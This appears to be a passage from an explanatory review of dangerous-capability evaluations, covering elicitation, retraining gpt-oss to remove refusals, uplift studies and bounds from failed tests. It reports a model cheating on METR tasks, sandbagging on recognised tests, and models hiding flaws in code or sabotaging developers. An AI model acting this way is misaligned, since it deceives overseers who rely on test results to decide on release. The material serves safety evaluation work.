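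Epoch AI cites two reasons to think earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. First, the start-up AISLE claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Second, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. This was a hard test, because curl is heavily audited and its maintainers had already used other AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

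Skill at exploiting flaws also helps a model find them, because it can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to build a working exploit. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why users reported few false alarms. Measuring the rest of the gain would require giving an older model the same code, harness and budget.

### Training a model to do its worst

Extra tokens reveal little about what a model can do if it refuses to answer. Refusals are a particular problem when testing *open-weight models*, because anyone can download and retrain them, and the retrained model may no longer refuse. So before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of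 dollars to spend on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero. They then trained it on biology with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges.

In biology, the largest change came on a set of written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, so its score did not measure its knowledge. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser.

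Other weaknesses remained after retraining. The model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. Asking many copies of the model a multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer didn't help either. These failures are better evidence of missing ability than the refusals were.

The gap in hacking was small. Retraining raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the model seldom used the browser. The researchers tried other methods, including imitating a stronger model's solutions and choosing the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve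 75% of the challenges at least once. On the simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues blame most of the remaining failures on the models' general weaknesses as agents, such as bad time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. Some of these resemble the failures that METR considers easy to fix, but further training didn't fix them. A better harness might have, since the researchers used simple ones and acknowledge that other studies got better performance from models by splitting the work between several agents.

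The original training data may also have limited what retraining could recover. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of it and halved some of the other biology data. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss scored about the same as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, so restoring that data would probably not be an easy way to raise gpt-oss's scores. They say restoring the hazardous documents might help, but that would teach the model something new.

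OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in biology or hacking. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company was judging its own product, but it also published results that ordinary tests of a released model would have missed.

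### People with a model

A model that answers questions about biology doesn't carry out the laboratory work. *Uplift studies* therefore measure how much better people do at a task when they have access to a model. They test the person and the model together, and each can make up for what the other lacks.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it. In an invented example, 20% of novices complete a task alone, the model completes it 60% of the time, and 50% of novices complete it with the model's help, so the uplift is 50 / 20 = 2.5. But the novices with the model's help did worse than the model alone, so they may have ignored good advice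 or asked the wrong questions.

Without the score for the model alone, a tester would miss this. The combined score would be a fair estimate of what those novices could do that day, but a poor one of what the model could contribute. Practice or a better harness might close the gap, and Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to vary such conditions deliberately.

The ratio treats an increase from 1% to 5% the same as one from 20% to 100%, though the second is far more alarming. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. Reporting the original percentages alongside the ratio would avoid most of the confusion.

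Good evidence on how much models help people do dangerous tasks is scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and criticised them for having too few participants, lacking control groups and using methods that can't be compared. A small study can easily find no significant uplift when the real effect is large, so the reviewers recommend enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, and success on a harmless substitute may not predict success on the real thing.

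Trials with people can take months, and newer models may be out by the time they finish. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift between trials from benchmark scores, which are cheaper to get. If the benchmarks understate what a model can do, those predictions would too.

### Autonomous work

METR also ran short of time when it tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in 2024. It measured how well they could work autonomously and do AI research. The models did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. A little work on the harness had already raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended.

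With GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the bigger risk was that its score would be too high. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness, so its estimated time horizon depended heavily on whether cheating counted as failure or success.

METR also calculated an estimate without the runs in which Sol had cheated. The result was 71 hours, between the other two estimates, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. It was this wide because excluding those runs left no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. METR adds that the wording of the prompt and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may lie in the test.

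METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of what Sol could do. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

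## When does a failed test justify calling a model safe?

Developers deciding whether to release a model have to judge it on imperfect evidence, as METR did with Sol. They often argue that a model is safe because it failed a test of some dangerous skill. This argument has several steps, and each depends on an assumption that the test result can't establish.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| From "it failed" to "it rarely succeeds in this setup" | The testers ran it often enough and graded it correctly |
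| From "it rarely succeeds in this setup" to "it cannot do the task" | The model tried, and it lacked nothing except ability |
| From "it cannot do the task" to "no one will make it do the task" | Nobody will add the missing ability while the decision stands |
| From "no one will make it do the task" to "it is safe" | The task represents the real danger, and the model has no other way to cause harm |

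A developer can sometimes justify calling a model safe without showing that the model is incapable of a dangerous task. If the testers tried harder to get the model to do the task than any attacker will, it hardly matters that an even better effort might have succeeded.

### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose a model attempts a hacking task in 50 independent runs and never succeeds. If it succeeds on a fraction p of attempts, the chance of 50 straight failures is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

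(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 6% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

Whether a 6% success rate is reassuring depends on how many successes the harm requires. An attacker who needs only one and can make 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at that rate. Even if the true rate were 1%, the attacker would have a 63% chance, and the testers would still see 50 straight failures about 60% of the time. But some harms require a long series of successes. In its 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR points out that a model that completes routine tasks only 10% of the time is extremely unlikely to complete a task that requires dozens of them in a row.

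Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 straight failures, which would cost about $30,000 at $10 per attempt, the average for AISI's long hacking runs. If the 95% interval still includes the danger threshold, METR recommends either running all the tasks again or treating the model as above the threshold. Testers who keep testing until they get a reassuring result have to correct for the repeated testing, because chance alone may eventually produce one.

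But the bound applies only to the model, harness and token budget that the testers used. If the harness lacks a software package that the task needs, all 3,000 runs will fail for the same reason, and more runs won't show what the model could do with a better harness. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common memory flaw on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new harness from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

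### What would it take to succeed?

Suppose two models fail to break into a practice network. One works out the attack but runs out of tokens. The other has plenty of tokens but never understands the network's security flaw. An attacker can get the first model to succeed just by paying for more tokens, and its developer might raise the limit in a routine product update without considering hacking. Getting the second model to succeed would probably take further training. A failure caused by a missing peripheral is therefore usually weaker evidence of safety than one caused by missing cognition.

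A missing peripheral can still offer some protection if it is expensive or hard to obtain. The most serious biological category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a model that could make a dangerous agent without human help if connected to the necessary tools and equipment. A model that failed only because it had no automated laboratory would be missing a peripheral, but most attackers don't have such a laboratory either, and its owners can control who uses it. This protection could weaken as equipment gets cheaper.

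A missing ability can also be easier to supply than it seems. An expert hacker who understands the flaw could ask the second model to write the code, so the model's lack of that knowledge would protect better against novices than against experts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might pick up a missing skill from text in its context window. The developer's next model may also have the ability, so a failed test of the old model gives little assurance about the new one, even if the two share a name and a harness.

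### People drawing an ability out, or ordinary use setting it off

Safety researchers distinguish two upper bounds that testers might want to estimate. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that people could get a model to do by prompting it, retraining it or building a harness for it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most harm a model might do, even if nobody intends it, when something it encounters in real use triggers behaviour that never appeared in tests.

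A developer can estimate what attackers could do with a model by hiring a team to stand in for them and comparing the two groups' skill, labour and access. A hundred full-time specialists can probably get more out of a model than a lone terrorist. They can't outdo everyone on the internet who experiments with AI, but both the team and the terrorist can use whatever methods those people publish.

This comparison works best while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and act on the results. Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and no team can try everything that later researchers might try.

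Barnett and Thiergart accept that this approach could work for misuse, but think current tests very probably miss important abilities. Testers can gain an advantage over attackers by using versions of the model without safety training or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the weights. They may also be unable to match a government's hackers, whose skills are secret. Such hackers have less reason to use a model that is no better than they are, unless it lets them do much more of the same work.

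An upper bound is harder to establish. Suppose a company uses a model to write software and worries that it might insert hidden flaws. Testers can tell the model to try this on similar code, count how many flaws get past the company's checks, and use the result to estimate the worst case in real use. But that estimate is an upper bound only if the model is at least as good at hiding flaws when told to as it would be on its own initiative.

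Testing a *helpful-only* model, a version trained to comply with every request, makes it more likely that the model is trying its best. This works if the training removed whatever would make the model underperform. Training would probably remove a general reluctance to cause harm, because that reluctance would affect many training tasks. But a tendency to hold back only on a few important tests might never appear in training, so it could survive.

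Testers can instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill, which often recovers abilities that researchers have hidden on purpose. For this to work, a model that would hold back on the test must also hold back during training, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must actually change its behaviour. Any of these conditions can fail:

- If testers divide ten tasks equally between training and testing, the only task on which the model holds back may end up in the test set.
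- Human demonstrations may teach the model a worse method than the one it would choose for itself, since the best way for a model to do a task can be quite unlike a person's.
- A model may have learned a skill from weeks of experience on the job that short training exercises can't reproduce.

Testers can therefore judge fairly directly whether they have outdone a particular attacker, but they have no similar comparison for what a model might do by itself.

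### When the model can but doesn't

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a separate cause of failure. A sandbagging model has the ability and equipment to pass but fails anyway, so its failure doesn't support the claim that it can't do the task.

Repeating a test can't rule out a cause of failure that affects every run, such as a model failing deliberately or a hidden fault in the test harness. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a skill, and that if it had the skill and tried, it would have only a 1% chance of failing 50 times in a row. After 50 failures, the probability that it has the skill drops to about 1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that a model with the skill would deliberately fail every time, the probability drops only to about 10%, and even unlimited failures would leave it at 9%.

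Sandbagging takes some skill, since the model has to recognise the test and deliberately fail it. The possibility of sandbagging therefore weakens the evidence from failed tests most for strong models, which are also the ones whose failures people most want to rely on.

Testers can look for signs that a failed test understates a model's ability, such as failing easy questions while answering hard ones, or scoring well below the trend for similar models. These signs are less useful for unfamiliar skills, because nobody knows what a normal score would be. Fine-tuning can also help, though it is less reliable for skills beyond human level.

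Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It says this could be wrong if those capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes or if models recognise tests more often. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a subject for further research. If it occurs, OpenAI proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or replacing the measured score with a cautious estimate of what the model would have scored had it tried.

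### What Barnett and Thiergart think tests can't establish

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Like Branwen, they argue that tests can prove the presence of an ability but not its absence. They say more thorough testing of the same kind won't change this, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out a model's full ability.

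They also doubt that tests can give early warning of what future models will do. Developers often test for a *precursor*, an easier skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The gap between the two is supposed to give them time to prepare. But the dangerous skill may appear before the next scheduled test if the gap is shorter than expected, or both may appear together. A better harness, for example, could improve both at once.

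The timing of tests matters most for models that might act against their developers' wishes. A company can test a finished model for misuse and decide not to release it, but a dangerous enough model could cause harm during training or internal use. Testers may also fail to think of the relevant danger. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might identify biological threats that people had missed.

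A failed test can provide strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, though it can't guarantee safety. If several skilled teams spend months on a model with different methods and none gets it to do even the easy parts of a task, it would be surprising if a stranger managed the whole task the following week. Testers could also record how much past models improved after testing and use that to predict a likely range of improvement for a new one. A developer can act without proof if the probability that the model has the ability is low enough.

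The argument about models acting autonomously is harder to answer. Past improvements show what people have managed to get out of models, but a model pursuing its own aims might use its abilities better than people have.

### How much elicitation is enough?

The most obvious reason to stop testing is cost, even though more effort might always reveal something. METR designed its protocol for a small team working for about a month, at less than $2 million per evaluation. METR considers it "moderately good evidence" if a developer's team can't get much more out of a model in a month, since other people would then probably need a large effort to make huge gains. But the team may have overlooked a simple trick, and general progress with agents may later make the same gains easy.

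More elicitation can also make a test less accurate. Testers who keep adjusting a harness until the model passes particular tasks may end up with a harness that works only on those tasks, which is why METR keeps its practice tasks separate from the final test. Fine-tuning can teach the skill the test was meant to detect. Even a very weak model could learn to misbehave whenever a certain date appears in its prompt, but this wouldn't show that it was capable of such a scheme before fine-tuning.

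The resulting false alarms might lead a developer to delay a useful product or pay for protections against a danger that doesn't exist. METR wants the first threshold to be very cautious, but it suggests that a developer whose model crosses it should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive protections. METR acknowledges that a company under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants, so it recommends scrutiny by independent experts.

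Testers can stop looking for improvements at a reasonable point and add a *safety margin* for the ones they haven't found. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and measures its time horizon at two hours. If later improvements might triple that, the developer should treat it as six hours, which is still below the threshold. If they might raise it sevenfold, as a larger token budget did in AISI's hacking tests, the adjusted figure is 14 hours, well above the threshold.

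METR's protocol includes an adjustment of this kind, but the right size is hard to determine. Anthropic (2026) reports on the web page for its safety policy that its first policy, from 2023, included a fixed sixfold buffer for increases in a model's scale. A year later, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

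### What the rules ask of testers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey that covers earlier versions of companies' policies, found that only seven dealt with elicitation, while 12 included measures for accountability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* sets out a checklist for the institute's researchers. They choose a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. The institute uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, expertise and computing power. It can then draw more specific conclusions, for example that a novice probably couldn't get a model to do something but a well-funded team could.

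OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* asks testers to approximate the most that expected attackers could get out of a model. Testers should use the model's strongest settings, the best available harness and a version that almost never refuses, and fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. The framework also covers major new features that would make an earlier assessment out of date. But if a model's scores on automated tests stay below preset levels, OpenAI's safety advisers may conclude that it isn't dangerous and recommend no further action. The value of that conclusion depends on how cautiously OpenAI set those levels.

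This version dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing it after GPT-6 Astra came close to the framework's "Critical" level in hacking. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level. The company judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so it was assessing the model together with equipment an attacker might supply.

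The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers how companies assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models under the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, publicly summarises how the company does this. It repeats that elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities and calls for "appropriate safety margins", but doesn't give a number for them. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. That policy reverses the usual burden of proof, since a failed test counts in the model's favour only if the test is good enough to rule out the ability.

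Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides a margin by calling for earlier action. Version 3.1, published in April, added Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, these trigger assessment and protective measures once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies protections before models reach critical levels. Barnett and Thiergart's objection to precursors applies to this approach, because it helps only if models reach the lower level early enough.

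Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on tests chosen in advance. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. A 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold. Anthropic now says it can't specify in detail which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, and it promises to report publicly on its own models' risks every three to six months.

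For the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work, Anthropic says the safety argument can at first rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. As those limits become harder to demonstrate, it expects developers to rely more on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about how the model tends to behave. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was already becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

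OpenAI is also moving towards broader arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would help with Barnett and Thiergart's concern that a test of the finished model may come too late. OpenAI's aspiration is for the documentation to be as rigorous as the *safety cases* used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.
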